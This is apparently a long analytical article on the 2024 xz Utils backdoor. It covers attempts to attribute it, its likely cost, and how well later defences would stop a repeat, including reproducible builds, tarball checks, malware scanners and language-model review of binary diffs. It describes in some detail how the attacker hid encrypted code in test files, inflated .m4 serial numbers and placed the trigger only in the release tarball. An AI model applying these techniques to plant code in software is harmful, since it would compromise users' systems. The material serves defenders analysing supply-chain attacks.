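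Colomar's own figures support Hess. None of the 694 commits that Jia Tan entered himself carried the time zone +0300. Four carried +0200, all dated between 29 February and 5 March 2024, and Colomar had connected them with the final rush. On 12 April he explained these as well. Jia Tan had copied four of Collin's commits to another branch with an option that reuses the author's time as the time of entry. One copy gives both times as 23:21:26 on 5 March, the second at which Collin wrote the original. Colomar called the clue "a red herring" and concluded that Jia Tan had consistently worked at +0800.

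People still repeat the mistake. Jacob Bachmeyer (2024), whose script had helped Colomar find it, remarked that it had already received quite a bit of press. Sherman and Bibaud repeated the claim of an impossible journey in September 2025, and it is the main example in the guide to Defected, a program that looks for suspicious contributors. Defected also reports a sudden jump from Asia to Europe for Collin, presumably because Jia Tan's computer put its own time zone on one of Collin's commits while Collin stayed at home.

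Even a genuine slip would have shown only how someone had set a computer, because Git takes the time zone from the computer's settings regardless of how its internet traffic is routed. Sherman and Bibaud name six settings that control the names, addresses and dates on a commit, and explain that a script can apply them automatically. An operator who kept a separate computer for the false identity could set the time zone once and avoid slips. Jia Tan's record is what we would expect either from such an operator or from someone living in Singapore.

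Before he withdrew his theory, Colomar argued that a false time zone could still be informative, since an attacker who expected to stay hidden had no reason to plant clues for investigators. Bachmeyer replied that competent intelligence services prepare misdirection in advance. He added that such services also test their malware well enough to avoid getting caught this way, so one could not assume the attacker was competent.

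### Working hours and days off

Bachmeyer assumed that every time zone in the record was false and looked only at when the commits happened, which Git stores as seconds since the start of 1970. These times are harder to fake convincingly than time zones, because the operator has to either work at misleading hours for years or make up a plausible time for each commit. About 85 per cent of Jia Tan's commits fell in the five hours after noon UTC. The share rises to 91 per cent without the commits from 2024, when he was rushing to finish.

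| Place | Local time at 12:00–17:00 UTC |
|---|---|
| Eastern Brazil | 09:00–14:00 |
| Britain | 12:00–17:00 in winter, 13:00–18:00 in summer |
| Finland, Ukraine, Israel | 14:00–19:00 in winter, 15:00–20:00 in summer |
| Moscow | 15:00–20:00 |
| China, Singapore | 20:00–01:00 |

Bachmeyer pictured an office that held meetings in the morning and closed at 17:00 UTC. He objected to the Eastern European theory because the busy period only partly overlaps with office hours there, and he thought office work was unlikely late in the evening in China. But late evening is a very likely time for a volunteer with a day job in China or Singapore to work on a hobby project. The hours therefore fit Jia Tan's cover story, either because it was true or because the operator was careful to follow it. They also fall in Collin's afternoon and early evening, so an operator living anywhere might have chosen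 them to get quick answers from him.

Bachmeyer also found that Jia Tan mostly took Sundays off and often worked late on Friday night, during the Jewish Sabbath. He thought this ruled out the Israeli theory. It is evidence against Jia Tan working in an Israeli office, where Sunday is an ordinary working day, but a secular Israeli working at home could choose his own days. The holidays are also weak evidence, because people in many countries stop work at Christmas and a volunteer may have more time for his hobby during Lunar New Year.

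Bachmeyer called the pattern of hours a weak indicator. He was not fully confident in his analysis because it disagreed with earlier ones, and he published his script so that others could check it.

### Names and accounts

The longer form of the name, Jia Cheong Tan, which Securelist considers likely fictitious, seems to mix spellings from different Chinese languages. Such mixtures are common in Singapore and Malaysia, though some readers took this one for a foreigner's mistake. Bachmeyer mentions that Jia Tan connected to the chat network Libera Chat through a Singapore VPN, which hides the user's own internet address. The name, the VPN and the +0800 setting all suit a developer from Singapore, but someone inventing such a developer would have chosen them for that reason.

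The helpers' identities were much less developed. Their email addresses did not appear in known data leaks, and some used the mail provider Proton Mail, which creates an encryption key for each account. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* found that these keys dated from the day of the user's first post or a few days earlier. Users can replace their keys, so the accounts may have been older.

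The Intercept compared the use of the helper accounts to "persona management", an intelligence term for running several false identities. But a leaked document from the defence contractor HBGary Federal describes giving such identities an elaborate online past, which the helper accounts lacked. An agency with well-prepared identities might have been expected to use them, though accounts without a history were good enough here because nobody on the xz mailing list checked.

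Over more than two years, the operator seems never to have used a nickname or address that led to a real person, or at least nobody has published one. Anyone can manage this by starting with a clean computer and using it for nothing else, so it is better evidence of his patience than of who employed him.

### The case for a state

Schneier on Security judged that the backdoor and the campaign to plant it were so sophisticated that they "scream nation-state operation". *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, another Schneier essay, said more cautiously that nobody knew who had targeted Collin.

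People who suspect a state usually point first to the operator's patience. Jia Tan did useful, unpaid work on xz for more than two years before he planted anything. He had no known employer or sponsor and made no known attempt to earn money from his position. A criminal with his skills could have made money much sooner, whereas an intelligence service pays its staff whether or not an operation succeeds that year. The Economist's *A stealth attack came close to compromising the world’s computers* quotes the Grugq, a pseudonymous security researcher, who thought that this patience and the supporting accounts pointed to a human-intelligence operation by a state agency.

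The backdoor worked only with a single secret key, which is also consistent with a state attacker. A government has to protect its own Linux servers and would not want to give its rivals a way into them. American intelligence officials call this kind of access "nobody but us". Jonathan Corbet, the editor of LWN, thought the number of fronts on which the attackers had worked, including several attempts to get the malicious version installed more widely, made a lone actor less likely.

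Dave Aitel, an American security researcher, suggested that the hacking group APT29 was responsible. Western governments say the group belongs to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Grugq also suspected the SVR. The xz attack resembles one that came to light in 2020, in which APT29 broke into the software company SolarWinds and planted a backdoor in its network management program. A tool called SUNSPOT replaced one source file while the company's machines were compiling the program, much as Jia Tan's script did with liblzma. Securelist considers SolarWinds the only major attack comparable to xz in its focus on the build process.

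The xz backdoor resembles the SolarWinds attack only in method. Security companies publicly described SUNSPOT, the malware used against SolarWinds, in January 2021, nine months before Jia Tan's first patch to xz, so anyone could have borrowed the idea. The SolarWinds attackers gained access by breaking into a company's network, whereas Jia Tan spent years earning trust as a programmer on xz. Nobody has published any code, server or key that links the two operations.

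The backdoor's technical quality is weak evidence that a well-funded state agency built it, because it was poorly tested. It caused memory errors on Fedora, one of its main targets, and slowed logins enough for Freund to investigate. The Grugq suggested that the steps that hid the backdoor's purpose may have slowed it down. Haste could explain some of the other faults. State agencies also make mistakes, so these faults don't rule one out.

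### The case for a private group or one person

Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who uses only one name, told The Intercept that the attack was abnormally sophisticated in the care and time it took. But she saw no indication of whether a state, a hacking group, a rogue developer or some combination was responsible. She spoke soon after the discovery, but little evidence has appeared since that would distinguish between these possibilities.

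Several features of the attack that suggest a state would also fit a private attacker. Criminals have good reason to keep rivals out of machines they have broken into, and someone who planned to sell access could charge more if no one else had it. The supporting accounts posted so little that one person could easily have run them all. If the time zone was genuine, Jia Tan worked late hours in Asia, as someone with another job would.

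A single author would have had to write compression code that satisfied Collin, understand the dynamic linker well enough to alter it in memory, design a cryptographic protocol and manipulate people. Some programmers can do all of this, but they are rare. The uneven quality of the work is weak evidence of a small team, since the machine code contains its own disassembler while some of the shell scripts contain elementary mistakes. The same unevenness could also come from one very good programmer who took less care over shell scripts.

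A financial motive is harder to explain. A criminal group would have had to fund this work for over two years without knowing whether Collin would ever hand over release rights. It would then have had access to an enormous number of servers but could have exploited them only sparingly, because an investigation of any one break-in might have exposed the backdoor everywhere. A large theft or a sale to a rich buyer could still have made this worthwhile. A lone programmer could have supported himself with an ordinary job, but would have had to do demanding work in his spare time for years for an uncertain reward.

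A company that sells hacking tools to governments would avoid most of these difficulties. It has skilled staff, can wait to be paid and has customers who value secrecy. It might also test its product less thoroughly than a large agency would. In that case, a private company would have written the backdoor for a state to use, and both sides of the argument would be partly right.

A state or a company working for one seems the most likely author, mainly because few others would pay for years of work with no expected income. The evidence for any particular country is very weak. The time zones suggested Israel only because of a mistake. The name and the VPN suggest Singapore, but they may have been chosen to give that impression. The case against Russia rests on a resemblance.

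### What the operation cost

Nobody outside the operation knows how many people worked on it, but the public record allows a rough estimate. The figures below cover the 29 months from the first patch to the discovery. The low estimate assumes that Jia Tan's operator spent a third of his working time on the account, that the backdoor took one programmer six months, and that planning and sockpuppets took a few weeks. The high estimate assumes a full-time operator, two programmers working on the backdoor for a year, and a half-time manager throughout.

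| Work | Low estimate, person-years | High estimate, person-years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Running the Jia Tan account | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Writing and testing the backdoor | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Planning, management and sockpuppets | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Total | 1.4 | 5.6 |

The low estimate for the account is about 1,300 hours. Defected counts roughly 450 commits by Jia Tan, so this allows just under three hours for each, including the discussion around it. Many were translations or small corrections that would have taken much less time. If he worked all five of his busiest hours every weekday, the account would have taken about 1.5 person-years, near the middle of the range.

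At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, including overheads, the whole operation cost between about $280,000 and $1.1 million. It would have cost far less in a country with low wages. Equipment added little to the total, since the attackers needed little more than ordinary computers, a VPN and free email accounts.

Jia Tan may have been the only success among several attempts, which would make the total cost higher. An organisation that ran ten such identities and wrote a backdoor for only one of them would have spent roughly 9 to 27 person-years, or up to about $5.4 million. That is still a modest sum for a national intelligence service, and dozens of states could afford it, as could the larger sellers of hacking tools and the more successful criminal gangs.

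This affects how much defenders would gain from knowing the culprit. Solar Designer, who moderates the list where Colomar posted his analysis, reluctantly let it through and argued that developers had to protect the whole ecosystem whoever the current attackers were. Bachmeyer thought that a firm attribution would cause a political scandal and deter others. A scandal might deter a government that fears embarrassment, but many other attackers could afford an operation at this price, and some of them have little reputation to lose.

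## What changed after 2024 and whether it would stop a repeat

An exact copy of the xz attack would fail on a server running one of the newest distribution releases, mainly because sshd no longer loads liblzma there. An equally patient attacker who adapted the plan would still have a fair chance. Most of the defences that developers have proposed or adopted since 2024 each close one hiding place for malicious code. Several guard against a different kind of attacker, such as someone who steals an honest maintainer's key.

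Within weeks of the disclosure, Lins and colleagues at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, used the analyses published by then to divide the attack into five stages, and asked which known techniques might have interrupted it. They called their answers preliminary and ran no experiments, apart from a small survey of Debian packages. They grouped the defences by type, and the types correspond roughly to the stages as follows.

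| Stage | What the attacker did | Defences that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Building trust | Sent useful patches while other accounts complained | Paying maintainers, checking identities |
| Preparation | Added ifunc, took over the OSS-Fuzz contact | A second reviewer for every change |
| Injection | Added test files with hidden code | A second reviewer, generating test files from readable commands |
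| Deployment | Published an altered tarball | Building from the repository, reproducible tarballs, records of origin |
| Exploitation | Ran code inside sshd | Isolating libraries in separate processes |

Requiring a second reviewer is the simplest of these. GitHub can block any change to a project's main branch until another authorised person approves it. Jia Tan added the malicious test files directly, so this rule would have forced him to ask Collin. Collin trusted him by then, and new test files were normal for xz, so Collin would probably have approved them. In a project without an honest second maintainer, the attacker could approve the change from another false account.

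Being a maintainer also helped Jia Tan outside xz. When he asked OSS-Fuzz to stop testing xz with ifunc, an automatic check labelled the request ready to merge because he was a listed contact with a history of contributions. Google's staff approved it quickly. A Google engineer later explained that each project decides which of its parts OSS-Fuzz tests.

### Building from the repository

The trigger for the backdoor existed only in the tarball, so a distribution that had compiled the code in the public repository would have got a clean library. To build from the repository, a packager takes the exact version the maintainer tagged, or the archive GitHub makes from it, and generates the build scripts independently.

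Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server software depends on, and found that only ten used the automatic archive in 2024. For another nine, they could not work out where the code had come from. The other 42 or so used a separately made tarball or came from a separate download site. xz was still in this last group in October 2025, when the Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen audited it for *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*. Debian was building xz 5.8.1 from a tarball that Collin had signed.

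Building from repository source instead of release tarballs can be difficult. Malka (2025) explains in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* why NixOS shipped Jia Tan's tarball, although its packagers usually prefer GitHub's archives. A distribution that compiles everything from a small set of starting programs needs xz early, to unpack the source code of other programs. Building xz from its repository requires autoconf, but NixOS needs xz before it can build autoconf. The tarball avoids this circular dependency because it includes a ready-made configure script. Some projects have no public repository. Lins and colleagues quote the maintainer of the mail server Postfix, who said he would never want to share code before its release.

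The attacker could also have put the altered build file in the repository. In the Debian discussion that Lucas had joined, Vincent Bernat argued that switching to Git would not have prevented the attack, because Jia Tan would then have done this. Another developer replied that more people now build and test from the repository than from tarballs, so somebody might have noticed.

In the LWN discussion of *A backdoor in xz*, mdeslaur thought that nobody would have noticed the code if it had been in the repository, and that it was easy to spot because the tarball didn't match the repository. Another commenter, epa, replied that the attacker could have used either and chose the tarball, presumably because a commit would be more visible.

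The attacker's choice is good evidence that a commit was riskier, though he may have overestimated how carefully people read. The developer kpcyrd considered it a win to force a future Jia Tan to commit his backdoor where everyone could see it. Bunk, replying in *New supply-chain security tool* (2024), doubted that seeing it would be enough, so he challenged readers to find the malicious lines. Collin might have done better than most, because he often read Jia Tan's changes after they were committed and knew that build-to-host.m4 did not belong in the repository. Jia Tan would have needed an excuse for adding it.

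### Comparing the tarball with the repository

A distribution can keep using tarballs and check them against the repository, but the many legitimate differences between the two make this difficult. The tarball for xz 5.8.1 contains a configure script of 26,434 lines, a file called libtool.m4 of 8,488 lines and dozens of other files that are missing from the repository. In the backdoor attack, the attacker added 27 lines to one such file.

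Someone proposed an automatic comparison of release tarballs with the source repository for NixOS, but Malka thinks it would not work in practice because legitimate tarballs differ from the repository too often. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, considers the difference a feature because the extra files let people build curl without installing autoconf.

PostgreSQL, the database Freund works on, has solved this by making its tarballs reproducible. Anyone can run the same release procedure on the repository and should get an identical archive. If xz had worked this way, a regenerated tarball would have contained the genuine build-to-host.m4, and comparing it with the released tarball would have revealed the altered copy. In *Towards reproducible minimal source code tarballs*, Simon Josefsson proposes a simpler kind of archive that contains only source code. He tried it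 on Libntlm, a small library, using Git's archive command.

Both methods work only if upstream projects adopt them, and a malicious maintainer can decline. In the thread *GNU Coding Standards, automake, and the recent xz-utils backdoor* (2024), Eric Gallager suggested that distribution packagers run the standard release command themselves before accepting an update. Tomas Volf pointed out that the command probably produced a slightly different archive each time, if only because of the timestamps.

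Malka proposes building xz once from the tarball and once from GitHub's archive, then comparing the finished libraries instead of the source files. Extra documentation or a ready-made script should not change the result, so any difference between the libraries needs an explanation.

Malka tried this on the backdoored version 5.6.1, and the two libraries were identical because the attacker's script had stopped after finding no sign of a Debian or RPM package build. He then set the variable that the script checks for in RPM builds. The library from the tarball grew from 210 to 258 kilobytes, and its list of functions now included `_get_cpuid`, through which the backdoor starts. Malka admits that the test would therefore have missed the backdoor on NixOS. It would probably have caught the backdoor on Debian or Fedora if either had run the test under its normal packaging conditions.

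The method only works for programs that build reproducibly. Malka rebuilt the basic tools of NixOS at 17 points between 2017 and 2023 and found xz reproducible every time. In 12 of the 17 cases, one or two other tools did not build reproducibly, including the compiler gcc until 2021. In March 2025, he published a working version of the method for xz as a proposal to NixOS. An attacker could defeat the method by putting the trigger in the repository, since both libraries would then contain the backdoor. In theory, a malicious first copy of xz could also tamper with the second build, because that build uses xz.

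The packages Debian's developers upload can also differ from Debian's own packaging repositories. In October 2025 Kekäläinen found 93 per cent of Debian's source packages on its Git server, but nothing forced an upload to match what was there. He found one harmless mismatch in the xz package, where the two copies of a changelog entry had timestamps about five minutes apart. A newer Debian service, tag2upload, is making such mismatches rarer by creating the upload from a signed version in Git. It does not check whether upstream's tarball can be trusted, and Kekäläinen knew of no Debian system that did. He had seen packages whose maintainers made the "upstream" tarball by hand because that was easier than fixing the automatic download.

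### Regenerating the build scripts

Generating a new configure script had not protected Debian, because the altered .m4 file was still among the sources.

The usual command for regenerating build scripts, `autoreconf -fi`, can replace the .m4 files in a tarball with the copies installed on the packager's system. It replaces a file only if the system's copy has an equal or higher serial number, which is in the file's first line. The genuine build-to-host.m4 had serial number 3, and the attacker's copy had 30. Fedora 39's copy had serial number 1, so the command kept the attacker's version. When a Fedora developer lowered the attacker's number to 0, the command replaced the file with Fedora's clean copy.

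On Fedora 39, the correct serial number, 3, would have been enough to protect the altered file, since it is also higher than 1. The inflated number mattered for newer systems. Kekäläinen found Debian packages that contain the file with serial numbers 5a and 5b, and either version would have replaced a copy numbered 3. With 30, the attacker could expect his copy to survive for years.

A packager can get around this by deleting all the .m4 files before running the command. In many projects, however, the same directory also holds files that the developers wrote, and these have to stay, so someone would need to sort the files package by package. If packagers did this routinely, an attacker could hide the trigger in one of the project's own files, which no tool can replace with a clean copy.

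Kekäläinen would prefer projects to abandon autoconf and its related tools. Lins and colleagues also favour build systems that describe what to build instead of running arbitrary scripts. The attacker's lines blended in because ordinary autoconf files are full of similar commands. Those lines would look much stranger in a short list of source files. Many old C projects would have to rewrite their builds to make this change.

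### Keeping test data out of the build

The attacker also needed somewhere to store about 31,000 bytes of encrypted machine code, and chose the test files. A build system could remove those files before compiling and restore them only for the tests. With that safeguard, the search for the marker in Jia Tan's test file would have found nothing, and the build would have produced a clean library.

Lins and colleagues suggest that projects store the commands that create test files instead of the files themselves, because a reviewer can read a command but can't judge a block of compressed data. This works well for files that a program can generate, but less well for a file that someone damaged by hand to reproduce a particular bug. Kekäläinen wants the test files to stay in the packages because Debian runs the tests to catch regressions when compilers change.

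Using small test files partly addresses the risk of hidden code. The release notes in Collin's *XZ Utils 5.8.4 and a security fix* (2026) list two new test files, of 32 and 72 bytes. These are too small to hold an 88-kilobyte object file, and a reviewer can check them byte by byte, though older and larger samples are harder to check.

An attacker who could no longer hide code in the test directory would look for other binary data. The tarball for xz 5.8.1 also contains compiled translations, and the German one takes up 29,882 bytes. A packager can regenerate the translations from readable text, but pictures, fonts and sample documents in other projects often have no readable source.

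### Why reproducible builds would have confirmed the backdoor

Debian strengthened its commitment to reproducible builds in May 2026. Its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the software which moves packages into testing would hold back new packages that could not be reproduced, as well as updates that made a reproducible package unreproducible. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* dates the change to 9 May, and heise online's *Debian 14* explains that the rule applies to the preparation of Debian 14. Packages already in testing that had never been reproducible could stay.

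The release team relies on a service that tries to rebuild Debian's official packages and compares the results. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), the service runs rebuilderd, the project's program for monitoring the packages that distributions publish.

If the rule had existed in February 2024, Debian's build machine would have followed Debian's build instructions and produced a backdoored liblzma from Jia Tan's tarball. The rebuilding service would have produced the same backdoored liblzma, because it would have used the same tarball, instructions and compiler. It would then have marked the package as reproducible and let it into testing.

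The Guix distribution has a command for checking its packages against independent builds. Three days after the disclosure, Bachmeyer pointed out that such checks could have missed the backdoor. Compiling the tarball outside a package build would have produced a different, clean library, but reproducible builds compare results from the same environment, so this difference would not have counted as a failure.

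The rule does protect against an attacker who breaks into a build machine, as happened at SolarWinds, where the source code in the repository was clean. It would also have helped after the discovery of the xz backdoor, when Debian and Canonical had to consider whether infected build machines had altered other packages. With reproducible packages, they could have rebuilt each one on a clean machine and checked for changes. Debian's rule also makes Malka's comparison of two builds possible for more packages, because that comparison depends on reproducibility.

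### Signatures, records of origin and identity checks

A signature shows a packager who published a file. Newer systems also record how the file was made, which is called its provenance. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* describes two of these systems. SLSA is a standard for signed records that list the service that built a file, the instructions and settings it used, and the components it included. Sigstore gives a developer a short-lived signing key after an ordinary login and records each signature in a public log.

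Jia Tan could have used both without impersonating anyone. He was a real maintainer of xz, so he would have logged in to his own account, signed his own release and appeared in the log under his usual name. Two-factor logins, hardware keys and signed commits would not have stopped him either, because they only prevent other people from acting as the maintainer.

Lins and colleagues suggest a log that links a fingerprint of every release to the exact source it came from. If someone published a release with a stolen key, the key's owner could see the entry and raise the alarm. Jia Tan signed the backdoored xz releases with his own key, so he would have had no reason to report them.

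Jia Tan's attack would have been harder if an independent build service had made the tarball from the repository and signed a statement confirming it. He could not have obtained that statement for an archive he had altered by hand, but packagers would have had to refuse tarballs without one. He could still have committed the altered file to the repository or changed the service's build instructions, but either would have left a public trace.

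Identity checks go further because they are meant to establish who is behind an account. Debian developers already have to meet other developers in person and show identification before Debian accepts their keys. Lins and colleagues propose a similar check for anyone about to become a maintainer, perhaps through the European Union's system for proving identity online. They acknowledge that criminals can steal an identity or bribe its owner, and that publishing names could endanger people who work on privacy tools. A government could also issue genuine papers to an invented person.

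The distribution maintainers whom Vu and colleagues interviewed all saw the attack as a turning point. They worried about this kind of manipulation and thought volunteers might be unable to stop it reliably. But they were still all hostile to identity checks, which they would have to run themselves. They considered the checks contrary to their communities' customs and unlikely to work.

### Fewer libraries in sshd

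The most effective repair, and the least ambitious, was to stop sshd from loading liblzma. Since the systemd change of March 2024, libsystemd no longer loads liblzma when sshd starts. OpenSSH's developers went further in version 9.8, released that July, by adding their own short piece of code for notifying systemd, so distributions no longer needed to load libsystemd into sshd for this purpose. Collin also removed ifunc from xz in version 5.6.2, although his reason was that the speed gain was too small to justify the complexity.

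These changes would have broken the last stage of the attack even if every earlier check had failed. An attacker could still use a backdoored liblzma against other programs that load it, and sshd still needs some libraries, including libcrypto and the modules that handle logins. The maintainer of any of the libraries sshd needs would be in the position Jia Tan wanted. Removing a library reduces the number of people an attacker can usefully impersonate or bribe.

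Lins and colleagues propose isolating the libraries that remain. A program can run its decompression code in a separate process with very few permissions, pass it the compressed data and receive the result. Web browsers do this for code that handles untrusted pages, and Android did it for audio and video after a serious flaw in 2015. A backdoor in such a process could not access sshd's memory. Exchanging data between processes slows the program somewhat, but the researchers consider the programming work a bigger obstacle, because each project has had to design its own arrangement.

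### Scanning packages for malware

The maintainers Vu and colleagues interviewed outside Wolfi doubted that scanning was worthwhile and wondered who would read all the alerts. To test these doubts, the researchers assembled six collections of malicious software, with 10 or 30 samples each, and scanned them with open source tools and VirusTotal, an online service that passes each file to nearly 90 commercial scanners. For comparison, they used 1,866 Wolfi projects that they assumed were harmless.

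One pair of collections compares scans of malicious code before and after compilation. The researchers inserted simple malicious functions into 30 genuine projects and scanned the source code, then built the projects into packages and scanned those. They counted a single alert as a detection. The totals vary because some scans failed.

| Scanner | Malicious source found | Harmless source flagged | Malicious packages found | Harmless packages flagged |
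|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | 21 of 30 | 3% | 9 of 30 | 1% |
| Malcontent | 21 of 30 | 50% | 15 of 30 | 20% |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 of 27 | 59% | 20 of 28 | 45% |

VirusTotal rarely raised a false alarm but missed most of the malicious packages. OSS-Detect-Backdoor found most of them but also flagged almost half of the harmless ones. A distribution with tens of thousands of packages could not investigate that many alerts.

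Wolfi reduces the work by looking only at new alerts. In the researchers' test of this method, Malcontent produced 21 different alerts across 40 updates. Capslock, which lists what a program can do, found two more of the malicious updates than Malcontent but produced 853 alerts.

All this malicious code came from known examples, which are easier to detect. The xz backdoor was new, stayed encrypted until partway through the build and contained no suspicious text afterwards. Malcontent can now detect it because its developers added rules after the disclosure. The next attacker can run the same free scanner and change the code until it raises no alerts.

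### Review by AI models

A language model can look for behaviour that doesn't suit a program, even if nobody has seen the code before. *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on compiled programs, so the method didn't depend on whether the malicious code came from the repository, the tarball or the build machine.

The system first translates the old and new versions of a program from machine code into C-like code and lists the functions that differ. A model summarises each of these functions and rates how sensitive it is, based for example on whether it opens network connections, reads passwords or alters system files. The five or ten highest-scoring functions then go back to a model, which labels the whole update malicious or benign.

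For the main test, the researchers took 104 versions of six open source projects and inserted three kinds of malware: ransomware, a remote-control program and software for flooding servers with traffic. This gave 392 updates to judge. In the best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, 98 per cent of the updates labelled malicious were malicious (a precision of 0.98), but 36 per cent of the malicious updates were missed (a recall of 0.64).

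Three-quarters of the updates in the test were malicious, so the precision would be lower in a Linux distribution, where attacks are rare. The two figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about four of the 98 clean updates. At that rate, a distribution would have to investigate about 40 of every 1,000 clean updates, and might never receive a malicious one.

Udeshi and colleagues also gave the system the backdoored liblzma 5.6.0 and an older, clean version, which differed in 79 functions. Both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ranked malicious functions among the five most sensitive. GPT-5 flagged code that overwrites an address, queries the processor and then restores the address as "atypical for liblzma". The backdoor uses this sequence to start its main routine.

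GPT-5 then labelled the update malicious, whether it used its own summaries or GPT-5 mini's. GPT-5 mini also labelled the update malicious when it used GPT-5's summaries, but labelled it benign when it used its own. The smaller model had picked out the relevant code but didn't identify it as malicious.

This test was done in hindsight, so GPT-5 may have learned from detailed descriptions of the backdoor, which had been public for over a year. The researchers also reported no result for a clean build of 5.6.0, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 would have flagged that build too. However, they ran the main test with small models at a low reasoning setting to save money, and models have become much better at reading code since September 2025. The 0.64 is therefore best treated as a lower limit on what a distribution could achieve in late 2026.

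A model's findings also depend on what people ask it to look for. Auditors looking for bugs usually start with the source code and check whether hostile input could make it misbehave. In February 2024, such an audit of the C code in xz's repository could have reported every memory error correctly and missed the backdoor, because the machine code was in a test file and the trigger was in the tarball. Auditors looking for planted code have to include the tarball, the build scripts, the binary files and the finished library, and check what each part is for. Kekäläinen suggests giving a model a full list of differences between two releases and asking first for changes that might have introduced a backdoor, then for other security problems.

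Bug audits still help against one kind of planted code. An attacker can insert what looks like an ordinary programming error, which Lins and colleagues call a "bugdoor", and exploit it later. Fixing the error closes the backdoor, even if nobody learns that it was deliberate.

### Looking for suspicious contributors

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would analyse code changes together with the tone and pattern of developers' messages. It would use unusual behaviour to decide which parts of the software need a thorough inspection.

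The researchers looked for such behaviour in the records of xz. Between January 2022 and June 2024, Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines each time he edited a file, compared with 47 for Collin. Jia Tan's influence on the code, measured by how many files he worked on and who else worked on them, peaked around the time of the malicious changes, which he made at unusual hours. His messages also fell into two groups by writing style and mood, which the researchers thought might mean two people wrote them.

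Each of these signs has an ordinary explanation. Jia Tan imported large translation files, which would raise his average, and any new co-maintainer becomes more influential. Welsh and colleagues point out that he had also submitted harmless code at odd hours. One person may write differently when announcing a release than when arguing about a bug, so two groups of messages are weak evidence of two people.

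The proposal is a position paper and includes no test of the signs on other projects, so nobody knows how many honest people the system would flag. Suppose 10,000 people become co-maintainers in a year and one of them is an attacker. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest ones would put about 100 innocent people under suspicion, and it might still miss the attacker. Defected's report of an impossible journey by Collin was a false alarm of this kind. A careful attacker could try to avoid detection by keeping regular hours, making small changes and staying polite.

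### Paying and supporting maintainers

All these checks need people to run them, and Collin was short of time and energy. Lins and colleagues argue that a properly paid maintainer doesn't have to work on the project after a day at another job, can review changes more carefully and has less reason to hand sensitive tasks to a stranger. He is also more expensive to bribe, which matters because better checks on newcomers would make bribing an established maintainer more attractive. An attacker prepared to spend several hundred thousand dollars on a false identity could offer the same sum to an unpaid maintainer.

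Money would not have solved all of Collin's problems, because his health also limited what he could do, and a contract with deadlines might have added to the pressure. Lins and colleagues also suggest that companies that profit from a project lend it developers when its maintainer is overloaded. Jia Tan succeeded partly because nobody else offered to do the work, and in 2022 this arrangement could have given Collin a helper with a known employer.

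Distributions have the same shortage. Kekäläinen wrote that he might build the missing check on Debian's upstream tarballs himself if he found a sponsor.

### Who looks after xz now

Collin still publishes xz. *XZ Utils 5.8.3*, from heise online, reports that a 2026 release fixed a possible memory overflow, which the developers thought no real program was likely to trigger. Collin announced version 5.8.4 on 9 September, which fixed another memory error that could at least crash a program. He also added several of its fixes to the code of three older series, but said he would not release new versions of them. Version 5.8.5 followed on 3 December.

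Version 5.8.4 also extends the Landlock sandbox to newer features of the Linux kernel. Jia Tan's stray dot had disabled the sandbox in some builds. Sam James, a Gentoo developer, forwarded the announcement to the public security list where Freund had disclosed the backdoor.

Siewior remains responsible for the Debian package. The package tracker lists two others who help maintain it: Jonathan Nieder, who proposed xz support for Debian's package tool in 2009, and Kekäläinen, who had audited the package for backdoors. Version 5.8.5 was in Debian unstable by early December 2026.

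## Later attempts to win maintainers' trust, including by an AI agent

Before Jia Tan, another stranger had taken over a popular package by offering to help. In 2018 someone using the name right9ctrl wrote to Dominic Tarr, who had written a small JavaScript library called event-stream, and offered to maintain it. Tarr no longer used the library and earned nothing from it, so he handed it over. At the time, programmers were downloading it about two million times a week from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages.

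After a few harmless changes, right9ctrl released a version on 9 September that depended on another package, flatmap-stream. That package was clean until 5 October, when a new version with malicious code appeared and npm began delivering it along with event-stream. The code did nothing on most computers because its author had encrypted part of it, using the description of one program, the Bitcoin wallet Copay, as the key. When Copay's developers built their app, the code copied itself into it, where it could steal the wallet keys of users with large balances. Several published versions of the wallet contained the code. Developers discovered it in November while tracing a warning about an outdated encryption function.

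Like the xz attacker, right9ctrl did useful work first, wrote code that stayed inactive outside its target, and was exposed by a side effect he had overlooked. But he needed only weeks, because Tarr had lost interest in his library, while Collin was still working on xz.

After Freund's disclosure, other projects reviewed emails they had received. On 15 April 2024, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many JavaScript projects, published a joint alert saying that OpenJS had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders urged OpenJS to update one of its popular projects to fix critical vulnerabilities, but gave no details. They also wanted to become maintainers, although they had done almost nothing for the project. OpenJS gave none of them access. Its team had noticed a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects it did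 not host, and reported its concerns to CISA.

The alert reasonably said that xz might not be an isolated case, but the foundations confirmed only that the emails were sent, that the request in them was refused, and that the approach resembled the one used on xz. They did not name the senders or the projects, and they reported no malicious code and no link to Jia Tan. The emails resemble the pressure on Collin in 2022, except that nobody had first spent months writing good patches. Some of the senders may have just wanted their names on a famous project.

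In all these cases, the stranger needed a maintainer's trust. An attacker can do without it by adopting a package that nobody maintains any more, or by taking over the account or server of someone who already has the necessary rights.

### Abandoned packages in Arch Linux

Besides its official packages, Arch Linux has a user repository, the AUR, where anyone with an account can publish build scripts for packages. These scripts run on the computer of whoever installs the package. If a maintainer gives up a package, another user can adopt it under the same name, and existing users will receive the new owner's changes as updates.

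In June 2026 attackers used this rule to take over about 400 packages, according to a report on a Russian security site (Antipov, 2026, *В Arch Linux нашли вредонос-матрёшку*). The altered packages pulled in a second package, which led to a program that stole passwords and could reach browsers and cryptocurrency wallets.

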